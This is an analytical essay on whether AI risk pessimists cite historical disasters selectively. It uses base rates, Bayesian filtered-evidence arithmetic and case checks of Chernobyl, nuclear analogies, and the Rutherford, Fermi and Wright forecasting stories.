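# Selective citation of historical disasters by AI risk pessimists

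## What the charge is and what a cited disaster can prove

AI risk pessimists think there is a serious chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. They often cite Chernobyl, thalidomide, the 2008 financial crash and other cases in which the people in charge dismissed a danger. AI risk optimists, who think that chance is small or that ordinary trial, error and regulation will deal with the danger, accuse the pessimists of selective citation, which means naming the past cases that favour one's conclusion and leaving out known cases that do not. The optimists, and some reviewers outside either camp, say the pessimists leave out the warnings that came to nothing and the dangerous technologies that people learned to run safely.

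The journalist David Shariatmadari made the charge in The Guardian in September 2025, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit. They hold that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with something like today's methods, every human being will die. Shariatmadari found "confirmation bias" in their use of the past. They cite risks that people ignored, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl, but leave out failed predictions of disaster, from Thomas Malthus's argument in 1798 that population would outrun food to Y2K, the fear that computers would break down when the year 2000 began. He also conceded that a serial doom-monger can still be right. This limits the charge a good deal, because a weak historical argument takes away some of the book's support without making AI any safer.

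Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper alarms about new technology, had already compared Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who forecast mass famine, in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) starts from the number of technological apocalypses people have expected and looks for a common pattern in how such fears spread. Like Shariatmadari, it grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves to be considered separately.

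Optimists also face the charge of citing history selectively. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, objects that the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun cite fire, printing, trains and other technologies that survived criticism, and so compare AI only with things that have already proved safe.

### Four outcomes

To judge a list of past cases, it helps to know what else could have been on it. Warnings and hazards can turn out in four ways.

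| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True warning | Someone publicises a warning, and the harm it described follows | Airships are too dangerous for mass transport |
| Missed disaster | Harm comes without a heeded or widely heard warning | The sinking of the Titanic |
| False alarm | Someone publicises a warning of a harm that does not come, and would not have come without countermeasures | Passengers cannot breathe on a train at 50 km/h |
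| Quiet success | Design, rules or care keep a real hazard small, and it draws little notice | Engine fires in vehicles |

The airship and train examples come from *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, which takes the trains from LeCun. A commenter on the essay added the example of engines, pointing out that fire escaped from them many times and burned all kinds of vehicles until engineers worked through the failures and added firewalls and suppression systems.

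A list of disasters can include only true warnings and missed disasters, because every case on it must have ended in harm. However long the list is, it doesn't show how many false alarms and quiet successes occurred in the same years.

False alarms are easy to find because newspapers reported them. Quiet successes, such as an engine that could have caught fire but didn't, leave few records because hardly anyone writes about them. Critics who want counterexamples therefore tend to cite false alarms, and both sides omit the quiet successes. That is unfortunate, because these cases are awkward for both sides. The engine was a real fire hazard, as a pessimist would insist, but ordinary trial and error made it safe, as an optimist would insist.

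The outcomes are also less distinct than they look in a table. Whether a case was a false alarm or a quiet success depends on what would have happened if nobody had acted. Shariatmadari counts Y2K among the failed predictions, but it may have been a quiet success, because programmers spent the late 1990s repairing date fields. It can also be unclear what counts as a warning. Other ships sent the Titanic wireless reports of ice on the day it hit the iceberg. The public never heard them and the ship did not slow down, so the sinking is a missed disaster by the definition above, even though the ship had been warned.

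### Three things an example can show

Whether selective citation does harm depends on what the example is meant to show. A writer may cite Chernobyl to show that something can happen (an existence claim), how it happens (a mechanism claim), or how often it happens (a frequency claim).

One good case is enough to prove an existence claim, however the writer found it. If an official says that a civilian power reactor cannot explode, one explosion refutes him, even if a researcher combed the archives to find it. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, recommends this kind of deliberate choice. He advises researchers to look for "most likely" or "least likely" cases, since a proposition that fails where it had the best chance of holding is seriously in doubt. But few optimists deny that a technology can go badly wrong or that experts can be mistaken, so an example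 that proves only these points does not count against their position.

Mechanism claims are harder to classify. *AI Ethics*, a review from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, quotes a passage by Yudkowsky and Soares about Chernobyl and the Titanic that is mostly of this kind. When authorities insist that a disaster cannot happen, the two write, "human beings have difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun". Extreme cases are the right ones to study for a claim like that. Flyvbjerg argues that they reveal more than typical cases because they involve more people and more basic mechanisms, and that a random sample will seldom give the same insight. A random sample of Atlantic crossings would consist almost entirely of uneventful ones, and nobody could learn from those how officers behave on a sinking ship.

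A mechanism claim survives selective citation as long as it only describes how one disaster unfolded, but it is open to attack once it becomes a general rule about what causes disasters. Suppose a writer looks at ten accidents, finds a confident official behind each, and concludes that official confidence leads to accidents. That may be true, but officials may have been just as confident at every plant that ran for forty years without incident, and the ten accidents cannot rule that out. Political scientists call this problem selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases picked without regard to outcome, and the conclusions of all three changed. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on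 the same bias in qualitative research, argues that it should worry even researchers who have no interest in generalising beyond their own cases.

Selective citation does the most damage to claims about frequency. A rate needs a denominator, the whole set of cases from which the disaster came, such as all reactor-years or all approved drugs. A list of disasters gives only the numerator. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, made roughly the right distinction about four famous cases that pessimists use to show experts wrongly dismissing a technology. If the cases hold up, he wrote, they show that such failures happen "on occasion" and are very strong evidence that an expert's dismissal does not guarantee the expert is right. They are much weaker evidence of what usually happens, because the people who cited them had probably looked for failures or remembered the ones that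 suited their point.

Writers do not always make clear which claim they are making. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Yudkowsky and Soares say that history "is full of" examples of people minimising and ignoring catastrophic risk. If this means there are many such examples, it is true, and a few cases will illustrate it. If it means that people usually ignore catastrophic risks, or that the risks they ignore usually turn out to be real, no number of hand-picked cases would establish it.

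### Filtered evidence

The general problem is called filtered evidence, meaning evidence that someone has selected for what it shows before it reaches the reader. LessWrong's reference entry *Filtered Evidence* warns that such evidence can be highly misleading but is still useful with care. The best-known treatment is by Yudkowsky, one of the authors Shariatmadari was reviewing. His *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) asks what a listener should believe after hearing from a "clever arguer", someone who makes only true statements but chooses which ones to make.

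In the version of the essay hosted on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands either heads two times in three or tails two times in three, with both biases equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin is heads-biased could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. A short calculation confirms this. If the speaker chose those three flips before tossing, each head doubles the odds of a heads bias, so the report favours a heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker would have named three heads whenever there were at least three, the report favours a heads-biased coin by only about 1.4 to 1, since even a tails-biased coin gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time. If the speaker reported every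 head, the other seven flips were tails, and the report favours a tails-biased coin by 16 to 1.

Disasters work the same way. Suppose one hypothesis gives each of 200 technologies a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and a rival hypothesis gives each a 2% chance. Someone then presents three disasters.

If the three were drawn at random, the chance that all three are disasters is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 on the first hypothesis and 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008 on the second. That result is 1,000 times more likely on the first hypothesis, so a reader who began at even odds should be 99.9% sure that the first hypothesis is true.

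Now suppose that the person went looking for disasters and would have presented three whenever three existed. On the first hypothesis there should be about 40, so the search is almost certain to succeed. On the second there should be about four, and the search fails only if there happen to be none (a chance of about 0.018), one (0.072) or two (0.146), so it succeeds with a probability of about 0.765. Dividing 1 by 0.765 gives about 1.3, so the reader who began at even odds should move to about 1.3 to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis, or about 57%. The three disasters are as real and terrible as before, but they now provide very little evidence about the rate.

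Aird makes the same point in a footnote about the four forecasting failures he cites. He guesses that people found these four by looking for such failures, which seems almost as likely to happen if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time. He says he would judge differently if the four had been the first cases in a random sample.

A filtered list can still be good evidence if it is long relative to the pool it came from. Ten disasters out of 200 technologies would favour the 20% hypothesis by roughly 130 to 1, even if someone had searched for them, because under the 2% hypothesis there would rarely be ten to find. A list that ends early can be evidence against the higher rate. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky says a listener's confidence should rise as long as the clever arguer keeps producing points, then drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because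 the listener now knows there are no more. If a searcher had gone through all 200 technologies and found only three disasters, that would be overwhelming evidence against the 20% hypothesis. But writers of popular books stop for reasons of space and patience, so it is hard to infer much from where they stop.

The number 200 is invented, and it makes the pessimist's list look like stronger evidence than a larger pool would. With 2,000 technologies in the pool, a searcher would almost always find three disasters, or ten, under either hypothesis, and the odds would fall back to about 1 to 1. In practice a reader rarely knows how large the pool was or how long the search lasted. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a paper in economic theory, models an audience that cannot tell how many experiments the persuader was able to run, and so cannot tell whether she has disclosed everything.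 The audience reasons about what she may have held back. Under general conditions she still does as well as if she had committed in advance to a rule for what to reveal, which suggests that a reader's wariness alone does not remove an advocate's influence.

None of this justifies ignoring the disasters. Read the Sequences also includes Yudkowsky's warning against using filtering as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome fact. He reasons that people who are annoyed by an opponent's argument probably know the best points on their own side already. They have no grounds to assume that more favourable evidence exists which they have not seen, so they still have to accept the uncomfortable facts. A nuclear engineer who knows the industry's safety record thoroughly cannot dismiss Chernobyl because a pessimist chose it, but a newcomer who has heard only one side should be on guard. Since a popular book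 is written largely for newcomers, Shariatmadari's complaint has more force against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than it would against the same list in a paper for specialists.

However, he also searched for his own counterexamples. Courts rely on two biased advocates to bring out most of the evidence between them, and Yudkowsky thinks this works tolerably when there are only two possible answers but much less well when a question has many sides. The question here is how often warnings of disaster come true, and the answer could be anywhere from rarely to routinely. Malthus and Y2K, if both were false alarms, prove that people who predict disaster can be wrong. But someone looking for false alarms could find two whether one warning in ten comes true or nine in ten do. Putting them next to leaded petrol and Chernobyl gives the reader two selected lists without the total number of warnings,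 which is needed to calculate the rate.

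## The disasters that AI pessimists cite, and for which claims

The texts compared below all reached a large or influential audience. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is included because Shariatmadari aimed the charge at it. Lawfare describes the book as an attempt to explain Yudkowsky's grim outlook to a broad public, backed by extensive online resources. Two essays from those resources, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* and *Making Sense of the Death Race*, rely heavily on history. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also addresses a wide readership. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put his case to the US Senate (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023) and later spoke at a summit in India (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Geoffrey Hinton, who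 shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a warning in November 2026 that Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*.

This list is hand-picked, so it can show that pessimists sometimes cite history selectively, and what they use it for, but not how common this is.

| Text | Example | Outcome | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Challenger | Disasters | Existence and mechanism |
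| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cuban Missile Crisis | Near miss | Existence, then frequency |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nerve gas attack in Tokyo | Disaster | Existence |
| *Making Sense of the Death Race* | Scientists who harmed themselves | Disasters on a small scale | Frequency |
| *Making Sense of the Death Race* | Bridge engineering | Quiet success | Frequency |
| *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* | The first nuclear reactor | Success | Mechanism |
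| *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* | Castle Bravo bomb test | Missed disaster | Existence |
| Russell | Rutherford on atomic energy | Expert error | Existence |
| Russell | Nuclear power, aviation, medicines, food | Quiet successes | Existence |
| Russell | Agreements on CFCs and nuclear safety | Successes | Existence |
| NDTV | Chernobyl | Disaster | Mechanism |
| Landymore | Chernobyl | Disaster | Frequency |

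None of the entries is a predicted disaster that never happened, which is consistent with Shariatmadari's complaint. But these texts poorly fit the wider charge that pessimists ignore dangerous technologies that people learned to run safely.

### Accidents and near misses

Hendrycks and colleagues write that organizational accidents "have caused disasters including Chernobyl, Three Mile Island" and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They add that AI developers could suffer catastrophic accidents too, particularly if they lack a strong safety culture. That such accidents could happen is an existence claim, and any one of the three disasters is enough to support it. That a weak safety culture makes them more likely is a mechanism claim, and as a general rule it suffers from selection on the dependent variable. A proper test would rate the safety culture of many reactors or launch programmes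 before anyone knew which would fail.

Three Mile Island is also an odd entry on a list of disasters. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1979, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped. The accident is fairly good evidence for the overview's separate recommendation to use several layers of defence, so that one failure does not become a catastrophe.

The overview opens with a near miss from the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain and political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and on any other submarine in the area their agreement would have been enough. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be on board, persuaded the captain not to fire. The danger was real but the harm never occurred, so the case fits none of the four outcomes neatly.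 It is adequate evidence that a nuclear war could have started this way.

Hendrycks and colleagues hold that luck rather than wisdom has saved humanity from nuclear annihilation, and that on several recorded occasions one person prevented a full-scale nuclear war. But the longer a list of near misses grows, the more reason there is to doubt that all of them were as close as they look. If five crises had each carried an even chance of war, the world would have avoided war in all five only about 3% of the time. One can object that people only get to tell these stories where the war did not happen. That objection is strong for extinction but weaker here, since a nuclear war in 1962 would have left many people alive to write about it.

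For malicious use of AI, the overview cites Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, and this one attack is enough to prove that such groups exist. An optimist could cite the same attack to show how far a group with money and trained chemists fell short of its aim. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to close that gap. They estimate that 30,000 people can create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to raise that number by orders of magnitude and the risk to rise in proportion. This assumes that the newcomers would be as likely to be malicious as today's trained scientists. They may be more or less likely, and the history of Aum doesn't show which.

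### Where a few cases stand in for a rate

The charge is strongest against *Making Sense of the Death Race*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain why anyone would build a machine that kills its builders. As part of their answer, they say it is "not all that rare" in history for keen engineers to be harmed by their own inventions, and they give four examples. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury during his alchemical research. Thomas Midgley, who promoted leaded petrol, got lead poisoning from the substance he insisted was safe. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was a smoker whose findings helped people who denied that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and he died of colon cancer.

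Only Valier's death clearly came from his own work. Newton lived to 84. In Fisher's case, the essay notes that long-term smokers get colon cancer 39% more often than non-smokers. If smoking causes all of that excess, it accounts for 39 of every 139 cases among long-term smokers, so the chance that it killed Fisher is about 28%. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that there is a "statistically decent chance", which is fair, but it means that one of their four examples probably doesn't fit.

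"Not all that rare" is a claim about a rate, and four people from nearly three centuries of science cannot support it. Three examples likewise cannot support a later sentence in the essay, "History is full of smart, powerful people doing unreasonable things", which cites the chemist Linus Pauling's faith in huge doses of vitamin C, Napoleon's invasion of Russia, and Thomas Edison. Edison paid an engineer to electrocute dogs because he wanted the public to fear alternating current, which his competitor sold. He is an odd choice because he was spreading alarm about a new technology that is now used in nearly every house in the world. Alternating current does kill people, but fuses, insulation and wiring rules keep the number small. The episode could instead be cited as one of the cases that critics say pessimists leave out.

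The argument does not depend on the rate, because Valier's case alone refutes the claim that clever people would never build something lethal to themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that the comparison is loose. Fisher, Newton and Midgley believed that a dangerous thing was safe, whereas several heads of AI companies say openly that their product may kill everyone.

The essay's probabilities of catastrophe come from those executives, not from past disasters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. For comparison, bridge engineers, according to the essay, aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000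 over fifty years. Amodei's range is 10,000 to 25,000 times that limit.

The bridge figure is a target engineers aim for rather than a count of collapsed bridges, and the essay calls the AI figures guesses. Still, selective citation doesn't weaken the comparison, because the gap between the two professions would look the same if the essay cited no historical disasters. An optimist would have to argue that the executives' guesses are worthless, which may be right. Russell has made a similar comparison. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reported his warning that company bosses are gambling with human extinction. The odds in Russian roulette, one in six with an ordinary revolver, don't depend on any past disaster either.

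### Chernobyl as a forecast

People also use Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear reactor that exploded in 1986, as shorthand for a possible AI disaster. At the Indian summit, Russell said that nearly all the leading AI chief executives have admitted an enormous risk to humanity. He said one of them, whom he did not name, had told him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. NDTV opened its report with a stronger claim, which it attributed to Russell, that only a disaster on that scale could jolt world leaders into acting.

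The executive's remark is hearsay. Its claim is that a catastrophe which leaves survivors makes governments act, which is plausible but has no bearing on how likely an AI disaster is. Cases of governments acting sooner refute only the stronger claim that governments need a catastrophe before they act. Russell had supplied one such case himself in his Senate testimony, which cites the international agreement on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Alarming evidence was enough to make them act without waiting for a death toll.

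Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to rely on an AI Chernobyl either. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another essay in the supplement, they write, "We don't recommend waiting on some imaginary future 'warning'". They think a superintelligent AI would leave nobody a chance to respond, so any visible disaster would come from a much less capable system, and people could draw the wrong lesson by blaming that system's clumsiness. Pessimists who use Chernobyl as shorthand therefore disagree about whether a similar AI disaster would help.

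Hinton cites Chernobyl in a forecast. According to Landymore, he thinks it is only a matter of time before AI causes its own Chernobyl-style catastrophe, and Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reported a similar warning from him for Channel 4 News two weeks later. "A matter of time" is true of any hazard whose yearly chance stays above some fixed level, however small. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50% after 69 years. At 10% a year, it takes less than seven. Those rates call for very different plans, and the comparison to Chernobyl doesn't show which is closer to the truth. It conveys roughly how bad the event would be, but the forecast has to rest on what Hinton knows about AI.

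### The successes pessimists cite

Russell's testimony is the best evidence against the charge of selective citation. He was answering commentators who say that nobody can regulate AI, or that it is too late to try. "Many other potentially risky technologies have been regulated (reasonably) successfully," he told the senators, naming nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches. The last example was partly a joke, but food safety experts had assured him that far more rules apply to a sandwich than to an AI system. In all these fields, he said, the provider must show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it.

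He even gives a kind of number that lists of disasters lack. American restaurants need about ten kinds of permit, and roughly 50,000 new restaurants open every year. This responds to the fear that licences would stifle an industry, although it doesn't show how many restaurants the permits kept from opening.

One well-regulated technology is enough to answer the claim that regulation is "impossible", so it hardly matters there that Russell chose his examples. A critic could still call his citation selective, though in this case the pessimist is leaving out disasters. He calls nuclear power a reasonable success without mentioning Chernobyl, and medicines without mentioning thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects in thousands of children. Discussing false information online, he recommends a third-party rating system for information sources and praises the disinterested third parties,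 such as audit firms and title registries, that keep equity markets, property and insurance honest. He does not mention the failure of the credit-rating agencies, third parties that gave top grades before the 2008 crash to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The agencies were hardly disinterested, because the sellers of the securities paid them, but a designer of ratings would want to know about exactly that failure.

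Chernobyl recurs in these texts, but the testimony mentions neither thalidomide nor the 2008 crash. The texts are too few to show that pessimists seldom cite those two, though they do suggest that pessimists can cite medicine as a model for AI regulation as well as for disasters such as thalidomide.

Russell also cites a failure. "The last time we invented a civilization-ending technology, we got it completely wrong," he says, describing how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy in 1933. This is hard to call cherry-picking, because if nuclear weapons are the only earlier technology able to end civilisation, he has cited every case. The selection is in how he defined the category, and a single case gives almost no information about how often such failures happen. If he had asked about all powerful technologies, he would have had hundreds of cases and would have needed to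 say how experts did on the rest.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, is mostly about a success. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. High-school dropouts stacked the graphite and uranium, and there was no concrete containment. Fermi knew that the reaction would keep growing only once each generation of neutrons was larger than the last. He raised the multiplication factor to 100.06%, which made the radioactivity double every two minutes. After 28 minutes and 14 doublings it had risen about 16,000-fold, as he expected, and he shut the reactor down. If the factor had reached about 100.65%, the reaction would have grown too fast for anyone to stop.

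The authors conclude that understanding the chain reaction kept Chicago safe, and that inspectors and rulebooks would not have helped without that understanding. They acknowledge that Fermi could have been wrong, and cite the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which yielded about three times what its designers had predicted because one form of lithium in the fuel turned out not to be inert. They argue that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood a chain reaction.

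So a text can include a success and still choose it for a pessimistic lesson. The essay needs to examine technologies that people handled safely without understanding them, but it doesn't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Engineers made engines less likely to burn by studying the ones that had caught fire. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people could learn from failures with aspirin and engines, but could not with a superintelligent AI. That serious argument is far more central to their dispute with the optimists than Chicago is.

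Some introductory reading on AI safety uses less dramatic examples. The AI Safety Fundamentals course compiled *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, with extracts on nuclear arms control, environmental agreements and the military adoption of electricity. The course describes them only as "arguably informative".

### Forty-three works on the nuclear comparison

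The closest thing to a systematic sample covers only nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She searched two academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language texts, and added more from their reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, and excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendation. Her search did not depend on whether the history ended well, so it is much better evidence than a few famous texts, though many of the 43 are policy papers whose writers may not be pessimists.

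Hatz finds that the works cite both failures and successes. The failures are mostly diplomatic. Several works discuss the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected. Others cite the spies who got through the Manhattan Project's security, or the International Atomic Energy Agency's trouble enforcing its rules. The successes include the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which one work treats as a relative success, the checks that made some arms control agreements verifiable, and the reporting of accidents and near misses in nuclear power and aviation. Hatz describes the works on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic" because they treat nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines as fields with proven rules to adapt.

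Critics of the nuclear comparison usually object that AI is too different because software is easy to copy and hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree on the danger. Hatz answers that many of the works use the comparison for purposes that don't require close similarity. Some borrow concepts. For example, one group starts from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, and adapts it into a theory of rivals who could each sabotage the other's AI projects. Some use a past failure as a lesson in what to avoid. Others try to make international control of AI seem less outlandish by pointing out that presidents and prime ministers once heard serious proposals for international control of atomic energy.

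These are existence and mechanism claims, which selective citation harms less. Hatz did not count how many works cite failures and how many cite successes, so her review cannot rule out an imbalance. She does report that one work notes the lack of direct counterfactuals in history, and that another raises the problem of learning from a single case and possible bias in the historical record.

The second warning applies to one of the lessons she reports. In one of the 43 works, Boudreaux and colleagues infer from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. This explains the Soviet refusal well, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty also locked in a lead, that of the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons, and nearly every other country has joined it. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the treaty's success to the superpowers'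 mutual vulnerability and their shared interest in stopping the spread of the bomb, which doesn't explain why so many states without the bomb accepted an unequal bargain. A planner who knew only about the failure of 1946 would have had no reason to expect them to accept it.

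## Experts who said it could not be done: Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, which Russell cited to the Senate, is one of a few stories pessimists tell about experts who wrote off a technology shortly before it arrived. These are failed forecasts rather than disasters, but they matter because some optimists base their case on researchers who say superhuman AI is impossible or decades away, and such assurances are weak evidence if experts are often wrong about these things.

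The philosopher Toby Ord makes a modest version of the argument in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. He thinks that when an eminent scientist confidently dismisses a technology, people should take the doubt seriously but should not stake their lives on it. Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He says it is "very often the case" that a key technology still seems decades away five years before it shows up, even to scientists at the centre of the work. Ord needs only occasional failures, while Yudkowsky needs frequent ones. Both rely on stories about Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright, and Aird checked all three in *Failures in technology forecasting?*

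### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ord writes that Rutherford declared one night in 1933 that harnessing atomic energy was "moonshine", and that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered the idea of the nuclear chain reaction "the very next morning". Aird points out that Ord qualifies this heavily in a footnote. Rutherford's confidence had irritated Szilard and set him looking for a way to do it, and the exact date and how much of the problem Szilard had solved are subject to some debate. Aird thought Rutherford's failed prediction was less surprising because his speech had helped to bring about the idea.

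Szilard confirms the connection in his *Reminiscences* (1968), which he recorded on tape around 1960. He read about the speech in the newspapers and thought about it as he walked the streets of London. While crossing Southampton Row, he realized that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He didn't know of any such element. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium. He later ruled out indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained this as the splitting of the nucleus. Szilard heard the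 news in January and cancelled his letter.

"The very next morning" is therefore more than five years too early for any method that worked. But the same chronology weakens Aird's objection. Rutherford may have provoked Szilard's idea, but he did not provoke the discovery of fission, and Fermi thought of a chain reaction independently once he knew about fission. Atomic energy would probably have arrived at about the same time even if Rutherford had never given the speech. Szilard's letter to the Admiralty would be a better example for the pessimists. It is a dated record that Szilard, after pursuing chain reactions for five years, gave up on them in the same month that chemists found the reaction he needed.

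Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on what he meant. In the Times report, reprinted on the physics blog Backreaction in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he called them "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". A single collision might release more energy than the proton carried, but on average the beam used more than it yielded. Europhysics News (2011) agrees that the remark was true of single reactions and that only a chain reaction changed this. But Rutherford also made a forecast about the whole technology, and it was wrong. In Szilard's memoir, the editors quote him, from A. S. Eve's biography, as saying that physicists could not control atomic energy to any commercial value and "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

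The historian John Jenkin defends Rutherford differently, in an argument that Backreaction describes and Ord mentions in his footnote. He argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and played down atomic energy to delay it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford feared the release of this energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. Ord answers that either way the public could not trust what the leading authority told them. Aird replies that if Jenkin is right, the story is a reason to distrust experts mainly when they have a motive to hide what they think. This seems correct, but Jenkin's theory is hard to test, because Rutherford would have said the same things in public whether he was hiding his view or really thought atomic energy was hopeless.

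### Fermi's ten percent

Ord writes that Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and was overseeing the first one four years later. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says that Fermi "voiced 90% confidence that it was impossible". The story comes from Szilard, who recalled that Fermi reacted to his concerns with "Nuts!" and then explained that the possibility was remote. Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten percent, which Rabi thought far too high to ignore.

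Aird took the ten percent from another of Ord's footnotes and concluded that Fermi may have communicated badly rather than forecast badly. If a good forecaster gives many things a ten percent chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Judging Fermi would require a larger set of his forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes twenty independent ten percent forecasts, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one comes true, and people will remember that one.

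Szilard's account makes the estimate look even more reasonable. Fermi gave it before anyone at Columbia University, where the three men met, had tested whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Szilard and Walter Zinn did that experiment on 3 March 1939. Fermi had also thought of the chain reaction on his own, had discussed it at a private meeting in Washington, and went on to set up an experiment himself, so he was not dismissing the idea because it sounded crazy. Szilard says both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

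Yudkowsky has wavered on whether Fermi made a mistake. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he argued that Fermi's estimate of a ten percent chance of a chain reaction was too low, and that Fermi may have made it up, since nothing in known physics counted against a chain reaction. Soon afterwards, in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), he granted that the estimate "may have actually been justifiable". Others had persuaded him that every route to a nuclear weapon might have depended on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, in which case nuclear weapons were almost impossible.

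He left this concession out when he used the story again in 2017. It is also missing from *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay in the online supplement to his 2025 book with Soares. The essay gives the ten percent figure, but it treats "Nuts!" as a failure of judgment and includes the question "On what physical argument?" Yudkowsky had published a possible answer twelve years earlier. This is a fairly clear case of selective citation, because he knew of a serious qualification and omitted it for a wider audience.

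The concession would have helped the 2017 essay, because if a careful physicist could justify a ten percent estimate less than four years before the first reactor, then even the best experts may be unable to see a technology coming. A commenter on Aird's post made much the same argument. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power, if possible at all, was fifty years off. That would be a much worse forecast than ten percent, but Yudkowsky admits he did not keep the citation.

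The 2025 essay also simplifies what happened next. Yudkowsky and Soares say Fermi wanted to publish the idea and lost the argument. In Szilard's account, Fermi prevailed at first. He had agreed to keep the neutron measurements secret, but changed his mind when a French team published similar results. The head of the Columbia department then decided to publish everything. Physicists did withhold some later results.

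### Wright's fifty years

The third story is that two years before Wilbur Wright and his brother Orville achieved powered flight, Wilbur predicted it was fifty years away. The evidence is his own recollection in a 1908 speech. Aird suggests that he may have made the story up, misremembered it as more striking than it was, or made the prediction only out of frustration. Even if he meant it, it was one private remark during years of work, so it has little bearing on forecasts that experts make in public.

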